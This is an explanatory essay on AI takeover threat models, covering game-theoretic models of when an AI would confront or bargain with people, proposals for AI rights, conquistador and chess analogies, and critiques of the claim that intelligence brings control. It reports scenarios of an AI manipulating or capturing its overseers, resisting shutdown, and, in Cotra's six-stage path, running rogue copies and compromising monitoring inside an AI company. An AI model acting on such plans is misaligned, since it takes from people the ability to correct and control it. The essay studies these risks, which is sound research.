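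- cooperating: *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))
- confronting: −*K* + γ*r*/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, *p* = 1% and *r* = 1, cooperating is worth about 50 and confronting is worth 99 minus the cost. The AI should therefore confront people if the cost is less than about 49. With γ = 0.9 it shouldn't confront them even if the cost is zero, because it would lose one step's reward and it discounts later rewards too heavily for the gains to make up for this.

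Saklakov assumes that a confrontation always succeeds and that the AI's situation never changes, so the AI gains nothing by waiting and should act at once or never. The result changes considerably if attempts can fail. If failure is worth 0 and the attempt itself carries no penalty, the patient AI, which would confront under Saklakov's formula, should do so only if its chance of success is above about 51%.

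The model is more useful for showing how people's fear of the AI could give it more reason to seize control, which would give them more reason to fear it. If people grow nervous and the risk of shutdown rises from 1% to 10% per step, the patient AI will give up as much as about 90 steps' reward to be rid of them, up from 49. Saklakov proves that if the AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, and both sides know it, no stable peace is possible. Rational people would shut it down before it could act, and the AI would expect them to.

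### Control without a fight

An AI has options between obedience and open attack. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) starts from people's power to override an AI. If an AI regards its goal as settled and doesn't think it needs correcting, that power is a constant risk to almost any goal it might have. The AI could remove the people who hold the power, but it could also comply with them, make itself indispensable or influence their decisions. According to Clark, its choice depends on how the drawbacks of these options compare, and can't be predicted from the argument about goals alone.

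This matters most for an AI whose goal is human welfare. It has no reason to destroy the people it wants to help, but it may still want to stop them from interfering. Very few people have the power to override it. If a thousand people oversee an AI that serves eight billion, the overseers are one in eight million of the people it serves, so manipulating them would barely reduce total welfare even if it ruined their lives. They would keep their formal authority but never use it against the AI.

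This calculation assumes that capturing the overseers harms only the overseers. If everyone is worse off when nobody independent can stop the AI, capturing them does much more harm. Clark also identifies an exception that doesn't depend on the number of overseers. An AI that thinks it might be wrong about its goal, or about how to achieve it, has a reason to keep people who can correct it, so by this calculation a welfare-minded AI is most dangerous when it is certain about both.

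### War as a failed bargain

People also have reasons to avoid a fight, and both sides could gain from a deal. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war is destructive, there is normally some settlement that both states would prefer to fighting, so anyone explaining a war has to show why they didn't reach it.

Suppose people and an AI are competing for resources worth 1 in total. The AI would have a 60% chance of winning a fight, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The AI can therefore expect 0.5 from a fight, and people can expect 0.3. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

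The two sides could still fail to reach a deal. If the AI has hidden its abilities, people may think it has only a 20% chance of winning. They would then expect 0.7 from a fight and offer the AI no more than 0.3, which it would refuse. A shift in power could also prevent a deal. If the AI's chance will rise to 95% next year, people can expect nothing from a fight then, and the AI could take almost everything. It might promise now to keep to a fair division, but it would have no reason to do so once it was stronger. People who foresee this may prefer to fight today, while they can still expect 0.3.

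*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI law by modeling the present legal position as a game in which people and an AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes switching the AI off or retraining it, which the law allows its owner to do at any time.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
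| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace gives the highest combined payoff, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Salib and Goldstein expect it to arise because a company that replaces an AI sharing 40% of its goals with one sharing 80% gains from the change, while everyone else bears most of the risk that the first AI will fight back. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and they accept that other orders are possible. For instance, if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500, neither side would want to break a peace worth 3,000.

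Some obvious remedies don't work in this game. Threats of punishment add no deterrence if the AI already expects people to delete it. The two sides could sign a pact not to attack, but no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover. People could grant the AI a right not to be switched off, but the AI would know that they would gain by withdrawing it later.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and a court can enforce a bargain of this size. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of only 3, but after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could get from attacking. They also note that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today,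 and that in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

The result is less robust than the figure of 1,667 trades suggests, because the calculation counts a trade in the distant future as fully as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only of a very patient agent. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per trade, an endless series of trades is worth only 300. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, γ must be above 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, this means that a reward a year from now must be worth at least about 80% as much as the same reward today. An AI with long-term goals could easily be that patient, so the AIs most likely to want control are also the ones most likely to value a long peace.

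The change in the law also leaves mutual fear in place. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking, since this gives it 1,000 and trading gives it nothing. If long-run trade is worth 6,000, the AI does better by trading only if it thinks the chance of people attacking is below 50%. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law helps here too, because judges, police and companies will mostly follow it and everyone can plan on that. But people don't always respect rights, even when they would benefit from doing so. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which stifled the country's trade by seizing the property of Jewish merchants.

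### Promises across a widening gap

The model assumes fixed payoffs, but the larger argument is about an AI that keeps getting stronger. A deal that suits an AI with a 20% chance of winning may not suit it once its chance reaches 95%. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs secure ownership of their own software and of the computers they need to exist, on the grounds that violent takeover would then be a needlessly risky way to stay alive. The paper also raises the objection that a superintelligence might accept such a contract only while it was the safest option.

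That objection is a form of the treacherous turn. Trade makes the AI richer, and an AI that has spent ten years buying computers has more to fight with than one that never owned any. Salib and Goldstein recognize part of the problem. They would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves, since either could suddenly upset the balance of power. They would also deny AIs any general right to privacy, since people need to know how strong an AI is to bargain with it. These limits would make the peace more stable but less attractive to an ambitious AI. An AI that most wants more copies of itself, for example, would gain little from a deal that forbids copying.

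Rights could also make people's own promises more believable. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), existing law would let people keep an off-switch for an AI that has rights, if they followed fair procedures before using it. AIs that people can delete at will may be less inclined to cooperate. A fair hearing raises *S* by making an arbitrary shutdown less likely, but it doesn't stop *q* from rising.

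Salib and Goldstein mention a grimmer way to deter an AI from taking over, which is to build a system that would destroy whatever the AI wanted if it did. If failure were worth nothing to the AI, a system that halved the value of control would double the chance of success the AI needed for an attempt to be worthwhile. But people would have to live with a system built to wreck their own economy, and a capable enough AI might disable it before taking over.

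### What people would have left to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something to offer. *Comparative advantage* is the standard reason for thinking they always will. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but she should still hire Betty, because she can earn $500 by spending that half hour on legal work.

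An AI looking for prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers for the same reason, even if it could maintain them better itself. An AI can copy itself, so it won't be short of time, but it may be short of chips, because there are always more primes to find, however clever it becomes. People don't need AI chips to live, so the AI could save its chips for finding primes and give people things it can produce with few chips, such as medical discoveries, in return for their work.

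Salib and Goldstein accept that the safety benefit of giving an AI rights disappears if the AI is short of something people need. If energy is the bottleneck, the AI could use the power that goes into growing food or heating homes. It would maintain its own servers more efficiently than people could, and they say its best course would be to take the power stations.

The argument also has a gap where people do remain useful. Comparative advantage shows that trading with people is better than having nothing to do with them, but not that it is better than ruling them. Conquerors have often kept the conquered at work, and an AI that had taken control without killing anyone could likewise put people to work on its servers without having to pay the market price. Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that an attack ends all future exchange.

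The strongest reply in favor of trade is that free people produce more than subjugated ones, and that a fight would damage things both sides need. This is persuasive if the AI needs a complicated economy that only willing people can run, but less so if the AI has robots. Salib and Goldstein limit their main claim to AIs of moderate power, strong enough to threaten people but still at risk in a fight. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Trade could therefore do a lot to keep the peace with the AIs that come before a superintelligence, but it offers much weaker protection against the kind of AI the classic argument describes.

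Even then, some AIs might want so little that people could easily win their cooperation. The AIs in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* want things like high reward or continued use by their developers, which people could often provide easily. Such an AI resembles the one with *S* = 0.9, which needs a 90% chance of success before it will try a takeover of its own. But others could win its help just as easily, and Redwood Research warns that another misaligned AI, or a person trying to seize power, could do so with a slightly better offer.

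### Attempts that make no sense

The argument so far assumes that an AI attempts a takeover only if it sees at least some realistic chance of success, and that its view of its chances is reasonably accurate. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) makes both assumptions explicit.

*Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) drops that assumption. Training might lead a model to seek power for its own sake, either because the model has taken on a power-hungry persona or because reinforcement learning rewarded power-seeking. Models also have very uneven abilities. They can be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer, but poor at judging whether a step helps a larger plan. Such a model could skilfully carry out a dangerous part of a plan that had no plausible chance of working. For example, it might shut down a city's electricity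 to start a revolution without knowing what to do next.

Taylor's argument rests on imagined scenarios, so it establishes a possibility but not how likely it is. It still fits the decision model, because an AI that needs a 10% chance of success will act if it believes its chance is 15%, even if the true chance is one in a million. Running many copies of a model makes this problem worse. If a company runs 100,000 copies and each judges its situation separately, the first to act may well be the one that most overestimates its chance. An AI that wants power for its own sake might act without estimating its chance at all.

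If Taylor is right, the danger starts earlier than the classic argument implies, because a model can do serious damage long before it is capable of taking control. Offering the model better terms for cooperating might not help much, since a model that can't judge a plan may also misjudge an offer. Taylor recommends more option control, which limits what a model can do whether or not its reasons make sense.

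A hopeless attempt would at least warn people. They could find out which safeguards the model got past and repair them before facing an AI that could wait.

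## How a capability gap could turn into control

Success, the last step of the argument, is the claim that an AI far enough ahead of people could take control from them. The AI would start at a disadvantage, since people control the computers it runs on, the power stations that supply them and every army in the world. Anyone who defends this step has to explain how better thinking could overcome that disadvantage.

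### What the gap consists of

An AI could have several advantages over people at once. Amodei's image of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" combines most of them, but they have different effects, and an AI could have some without the others.

The AI's most obvious advantage is that it has better ideas than people do. Amodei imagines a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop there. In about a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. MIRI also points out that the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

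Amodei also expects such a model to think and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even at 10 times, an AI could do ten weeks' worth of human thinking while a security team spent a week agreeing on a response. But speed helps little when the AI has to wait for physical processes, such as concrete setting or cells growing.

The number of copies matters too. The computers that train a model can later run millions of copies of it, and a million copies working at ten times human speed do as much thinking as ten million people. Extra copies help most with work that divides easily, such as searching a million documents for a mistake. If each step depends on the one before, they add little and speed matters more.

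Ten million people would need managers and meetings to coordinate, and some of them would talk to journalists. Copies of one AI model might coordinate much better, because they start with the same knowledge and can pass each other complete records of their work. But they wouldn't necessarily share a goal, and if each copy wanted a high score for itself, they would be rivals.

The last part is breadth of knowledge. A single model can know a lot about contract law, virology and accounting, and may notice connections that three specialists would miss.

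Experiments on persuasion show that speed, breadth and insight can contribute separately to an AI's advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly, rather than from deeper insight into people.

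### How a lead could grow

Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* describes a lead over everyone else, so an AI could gain one by improving quickly or lose one because its opponents improved too. In *Superintelligence* he considers the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It didn't try to conquer the world, and whether it could have is debatable. Bostrom thinks an AI might be less likely to hold back, because human leaders are often unsure of their chances, divided among themselves and content with less than everything.

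The same lead in time produces a larger gap in capability when the technology improves faster. If capability doubles every *d* months and one developer is *L* months ahead of the next, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. These numbers are only illustrative because capability has no single scale, but this effect is why people who expect very fast progress also tend to expect a decisive advantage.

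Progress could become that fast if AI took over the work of improving AI, a loop Good described in 1965. Whether the loop would speed up depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If every improvement is equally hard, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and an endless series would fit into two years, though physical limits would end it before then. If each improvement is twice as hard as the last, each takes a year and progress is steady. If each is three times as hard, the second takes a year and a half and the third more than two years, so progress slows down even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

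Research also involves waiting for experiments to run, and experiments need chips. If waiting takes up half of a project's time, even infinitely fast researchers could only finish it twice as quickly. Anthropic has described a future in which AI systems improve themselves without human help and only computing power limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That limit could be tight, but an AI that found ways to get more from each chip would loosen it.

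AI already does part of this work. Anthropic says Claude writes most of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the share at 80%, and The Decoder puts it at over 90%.

Judgement about what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. It also cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that the length of task AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, rather than every seven as before.

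These rapid rates of change make the first part of the loop look real, but none of them measures control. An AI could do all of a company's research while the staff kept the power to stop it, and Hackenburg's chatbots were not tested on persuading anyone to give up an army.

### Routes from capability to control

Amodei thinks a country of geniuses could divide its efforts among software, cyber operations, new physical technology, relationship building and statecraft, and would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Proponents usually name five routes to control, which an AI could combine.

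- *Money.* An AI could earn or steal it, then spend it on computers and on people who needn't know whom they are working for.
- *Persuasion.* It could win over voters, officials or the staff who are supposed to be watching it.
- *Cyber operations.* Breaking into other people's systems would give it information, computing power and influence over whatever those systems run.
- *New technology.* Better weapons or robots could reduce its need for human help and its fear of human force.
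- *Delegated authority.* People may simply hand over decisions, because the AI makes them better or more cheaply.

Laboratory studies of persuasion usually ask about opinions, but Hackenburg and colleagues also measured real donations. They found that their AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising money for Save the Children. But many people are already half willing to give to a popular charity, whereas someone who guards a data centre has strong reasons to refuse an AI's requests, colleagues to consult and time to think.

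All five routes could give an AI power, but some bring it closer to control than others. An AI with a billion dollars in the bank is powerful only as long as the bank follows its instructions. An AI that has persuaded a president depends on the president staying persuaded and in office. Technology could give an AI control more directly, because a weapon works even on people who object to it. Authority that people delegate to an AI becomes control once they can no longer take it back.

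An AI has no body, which Amodei calls the best possible counterargument. He answers that it could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of robots. He also doubts that it would need a physical presence, since people already do a great deal for others they have never met. A general, for example, relies on soldiers to fire the guns. But soldiers obey a general because they recognise his authority, so an AI that controlled no machines would need such authority itself or have to use someone else's.

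### A path through an AI company

In August 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described how an AI might acquire such authority, starting with the company that built it. She had helped to investigate an incident the month before in which AI agents had cooperated in a cyberattack. Her path has roughly six stages:

1. Agents at work inside an AI company set up a *rogue deployment*, meaning copies that keep running on the company's computers without its permission or knowledge.
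2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that should detect and remove them.
3. The staff, who know nothing about this, keep adding computers and training more capable models. The agents recruit these models and try to make sure that they share the group's aims.
4. The new models hide the deployment better and extend it.
5. The company delegates more and more of its work to AI, including the development of later models, until the agents effectively run the company.
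6. Governments and armed forces have meanwhile come to depend on the company's systems, and the agents use that dependence to seize military and other physical power.

Cotra thought the most advanced agents would probably be capable of the first stage within six months. She wasn't predicting a takeover in that time, though some readers thought she was.

Cotra's path doesn't require a secret superweapon, a sudden leap in intelligence, or agents that can defeat an army when they start. The agents have to stay hidden, and if they are good at their work, people will delegate to them and supply most of what they need later because it is profitable. By the time anyone knows there is a conflict, much of the world's infrastructure depends on the agents, so the path avoids the difficulty of one clever program facing the whole world.

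The third stage, in which the agents have to ensure that newer and more capable models share their aims, is harder than it looks. According to MIRI, nobody knows how to give an AI any particular goal. The agents may not know how either, and they would have to do it without anyone noticing. They would have some advantages, such as knowing more about how models like themselves respond to training. A group that failed at this stage might help create its own replacement, but people would be no safer if the replacement was also misaligned.

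Cotra says least about the last stage. A company that supplies an army's software can disable that software, but it doesn't automatically command the soldiers. The agents would be much closer to command if their systems also drafted the orders, passed them on and reported whether anyone had carried them out. How far governments go in that direction is partly a political choice, and they could keep some of these jobs for people.

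### Chess with missing pieces

No one has observed a contest between people and a superintelligence, so both sides of the dispute argue from analogies. Games are the most popular, because there the advantage of skill is easy to measure. Chess players have *Elo ratings*, which are calculated from their results. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, her expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

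1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 91%, and a player with an 800-point lead has one of 99%. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the chess program Stockfish's rating at about 3700, more than 800 points above the human record of 2882. The essay argues that Stockfish still doesn't understand every kind of position better than every human. It beats them anyway, and an AI might likewise beat people overall without being better at everything.

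The formula describes how much skill matters in chess, and we can't use it to work out how much skill matters elsewhere. In noughts and crosses, for example, anyone who has learned to play properly can draw against any machine, however capable. Defenders of the argument reply that the real world offers vastly more possible moves than chess, so it leaves more room for skill. That seems right, but unlike chess players, the two sides in a struggle for control would start with very different resources.

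Chess players can remove that equality by giving *odds*, which means the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes trying this against Stockfish. Titotal is a club-level amateur with an estimated rating of 1100 and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of winning a normal game against it. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mostly by avoiding obvious mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Without two bishops, Stockfish split four games evenly. Without a rook, it won almost every time, and titotal needed about 50 games to beat it once. Titotal concluded that some disadvantage in resources is always too large for intelligence to overcome.

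Readers who discussed the experiment on LessWrong, under the title *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It assumes that the other player will find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that only a weak player would fall into. Another program, Leela Chess Zero, has versions trained to play with missing pieces against good but fallible humans, and these do far better than Stockfish.

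In November 2025, strong players at a chess club in Jerusalem played 31 slow games against Leela while it was missing a rook. Their average rating was 2166, about a thousand points above titotal's. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, as Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Nobody beat it with less than 97% on an automatic measure of accuracy. The project's estimates of who could now expect an even match look like this:

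| Leela starts without | Time for each player | Human who would score about half |
|---|---|---|
| Its queen | 5 minutes, plus 3 seconds a move | Someone rated between 2300 and 2400 |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | An international master, about 2400 |
| A knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | A strong grandmaster, about 2600 |

The estimate for the queen comes from the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on the project and whom the LessWrong discussion quotes.

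Extra time helps the human a great deal. The grandmaster Awonder Liang played 14 games against Leela with an extra knight, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He lost six and drew four of the ten fastest games, but won one and drew three of the four slower ones. Another grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, then won a slow match with the same advantage, though *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes it as close. Leela later gave up its queen for a knight in more than 400 games against masters and grandmasters, with about three minutes a side. Only one player, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

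Titotal's general point still holds, because even Leela would lose to a grandmaster who had an extra queen and plenty of time. But skill can make up for a much larger disadvantage than the experiment suggested. Skill also counted for most when people had to hurry, which matters because an AI that thinks ten times as fast as people can make them hurry.

In other respects chess is a poor model. The pieces can't change sides, nobody can invent a new one, and both players know that a game is in progress. Several people in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a clever player with few resources wouldn't start an open fight. It would cooperate, find allies and build up its resources in secret. Titotal accepts that secrecy, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side, but thinks that the imbalance in resources could be far greater than a queen's worth if people discover the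 AI early. An AI that still depended on one known building full of computers could do little to defend itself against a missile. Much therefore depends on whether people would find out in time, which we can't learn from chess.

### People and other apes

Russell makes another comparison, which he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends almost entirely on what people decide. If a modest difference in intelligence gave people that much control over other apes, a smarter AI might gain as much control over people.

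The difference in brains may not have done this by itself. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people controlled very little. Their power grew as each generation added to what it had learned from the last. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates this with European explorers who got into trouble in places where the local people lived well. In 1861, Burke and Wills starved beside an Australian creek that had supported the Yandruwandha for generations. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they did not know how to find and prepare the local food.

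Tests on young children also support this. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that two-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from others. So human success does seem to come from a difference in individual ability. That difference may have been mainly in the ability to learn from other people, and its effects took a very long time to build up.

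If accumulated culture is what gives a species control, AI could accumulate it much faster than people did. A language model begins with much of humanity's written knowledge, and anything one copy discovers could reach all the others within minutes. But people have the same written knowledge and can use what AI discovers, whereas a gorilla can't read a manual or fire a rifle. For the comparison with gorillas to hold, AI would have to learn things faster than people could make use of them, or keep the important ones secret.

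### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

Unlike the gorillas, the Aztecs and Incas had a chance to understand what was happening, but they still lost to small groups of foreigners. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that their defeat makes an AI takeover more plausible. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had fallen. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. Kokotajlo also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men and sometimes against enemies with more cannon. In Kokotajlo's view, these men had an advantage over their opponents in technology and cunning, but not a vast one.

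Many historians would reject how Kokotajlo frames the puzzle. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books and calls it misleading to ask how so few Spaniards defeated such large empires, because most of the people who defeated them weren't Spaniards. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. The allies had their own reasons for fighting. According to the publisher's summary of Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, local people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

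Disease is the other usual explanation. Smallpox swept through Mexico before the final assault, and a plague and a civil war had already weakened the Incas. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the qualification after reading three long histories. The historian Camilla Townsend gives him some support in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), where she notes that disease weakened Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, so it can't have decided the outcome alone. Albuquerque had no help from plague or civil war, though he didn't try to conquer whole empires.

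Townsend puts much more weight on technology. She agrees that without allies the Spaniards would have starved or lost to greater numbers, but she argues that technology kept the allies loyal. Horsemen could burn a village before anyone could organise its defence, and the villagers could see that Tenochtitlan couldn't protect them. Ships mattered even more. Seven arrived in mid-1520 and three more early in 1521, carrying men, horses and powder. Nearby towns tended to side with Cortés soon after a new ship landed. This counts against Kokotajlo's claim that the conquerors more or less managed without support from home.

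The experts disagree about how much Spanish weapons and armour mattered. Townsend says that metal armour made the Spaniards almost invulnerable to arrows. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo replies that many of them exchanged it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Restall thinks the steel sword mattered more than guns or horses, though a reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* finds this part of his argument weaker. According to the Native American news outlet ICT, Restall includes Spanish steel among the causes of the Aztec defeat, along with disease and political rivalries.

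Allies were important to the Spaniards' success, which weakens the picture of a tiny force overpowering an empire but makes the comparison with AI more interesting. In his talk, Kokotajlo describes a takeover as a largely diplomatic process, in which each victory brings new allies who help to win the next one. An AI might advise one human faction against another and end up as the real ruler when its side won. The Spaniards' allies thought they were using the newcomers against an old enemy, and some did gain for a time. Later the Spaniards broke their treaties and ruled everyone, though Restall stresses that the conquest remained incomplete throughout the sixteenth century.

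Kokotajlo's examples are also famous because they succeeded. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same end. One of the books in Dyck's review is about Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés and tried to seize the northern Inca empire in 1534. He lost many of his people in the snow of the Andes, and another Spaniard got there before him.

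Even the successes are not clear evidence about intelligence. Townsend insists that the Aztecs were as intelligent as the Spaniards, and attributes the difference in technology to Eurasia's much longer history of farming. Moctezuma had the coast watched from 1517, received constant reports on the Spaniards' march, and seems to have judged correctly that he couldn't beat them in open battle, but understanding the situation didn't save him. To repeat what Cortés did, a superintelligence would first have to turn its intelligence into something like his horses, steel and ships.

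## Whether greater intelligence brings control

Most critics of the Success step accept that machines could become more intelligent than people, but doubt that greater intelligence would be enough to overcome an unpredictable world, slow factories, well-guarded weapons and rival AIs. Others object to the first step, Gap, because they doubt that any AI will get far enough ahead for the question to arise.

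### Plans in an unpredictable world

Intelligence helps an agent partly by letting it predict the effects of its actions. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that some things are impossible to predict at any level of intelligence. Its main examples are *chaotic* systems, in which tiny initial differences grow until they determine the outcome. One such system is the weather, which nobody can forecast in detail more than about two weeks ahead.

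Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simpler case. Each time a pinball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, it is about 240 million times larger, so an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds only eight or nine bounces. Quantum physics rules out measuring it much more precisely than that.

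AI Impacts contrasts pinball with noughts and crosses, which almost everyone can learn to play perfectly, and with chess, which people play far from perfectly. A much better mind has much to gain only in games like chess. A coup can depend on whether one general believes a report on a particular morning. If that makes taking over a country more like pinball, a superintelligence might be little better at it than a clever human conspirator.

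In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained people are already close to the limit of how well events such as elections can be forecast. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better, particularly compared with teams of people using simple software.

People often manage without good forecasts. In LessWrong's discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader points out that people cope with weather mostly by preparing for whatever comes. Expert pinball players keep the ball away from the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. A reader in the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* adds that only a fool gets into situations that require him to perform like a genius. An AI could likewise keep money in several countries and copies of itself on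 several networks, and wait if an election went the wrong way. Its opponents couldn't predict chaotic events either. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* concludes that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity.

This seems right, but plans that work however events turn out require practice and reserves. People learned to build good roofs over thousands of years of storms, whereas an AI might get no practice at taking over the world. It would also need time to acquire spare money and hidden copies of itself, and somebody might find them. So chaos doesn't protect people from an AI that already has plenty of reserves, but it does make some plans hopeless whoever designs them, such as one that needs a dozen governments to react in exactly the right order.

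### Experiments, factories and supply chains

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that stories about AI causing human extinction spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks the people who write these stories imagine that the physical world can be hacked like a computer. Kaveh mainly criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone by 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that someone would notice the preparations for a simultaneous worldwide attack.

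This objection has some historical support. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars also improved by practising, but this took over two decades because developers had to make each stage safe before expanding to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever learning requires experiments on people, as it does with new drugs and economic policies. They also note that electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and learn new ways to hire, train and organise workers.

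Some of these delays would not apply to a misaligned AI. Self-driving cars took two decades partly because their makers didn't want to kill anyone. An AI that didn't mind killing people could run riskier tests, at least until the crashes attracted attention. An AI that built a factory for its own robots would have no old workforce to retrain. But it would still have to wait for steel, machine tools and the results of experiments.

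Delays that no amount of intelligence can shorten may still provide little safety. Suppose that robots always need six months to double their number of factories. Going from one factory to a thousand would take about ten doublings, or five years, which is not long for governments to agree on a response.

An AI might also let people build most of what it needs. Companies will build data centres and robot factories if they expect to profit, and a patient AI would lose little by waiting for them to finish. While it still needed people to run power stations and mines, it would have good reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. Kaveh's objection is therefore much stronger against predictions of sudden extinction than against predictions of a gradual loss of control. Physical delays mainly give people time, which helps only if they realise that something is wrong.

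### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing intelligence at all. Like Henrich, they trace human power to accumulated knowledge and technology rather than to better brains. They therefore distinguish *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, its ability to change its surroundings. Like a brilliant prisoner, an AI might be extremely capable but have very little power.

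Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people could lose control of AI in two stages. Growing capability first gives AI systems more power, which they then use against people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that those who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first stage, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful, and engineers already know a lot about how to do that. A company can give each program only the access it needs for its task, known as *least privilege*. It can also make important actions reversible, monitor for unusual behaviour, and install automatic cut-outs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too quickly.

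Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend having a person approve every decision. They expect that person either to approve decisions without checking them or to slow the system so much that a less careful competitor wins. They rely more on companies' own interests, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They note that among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while Uber, with a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

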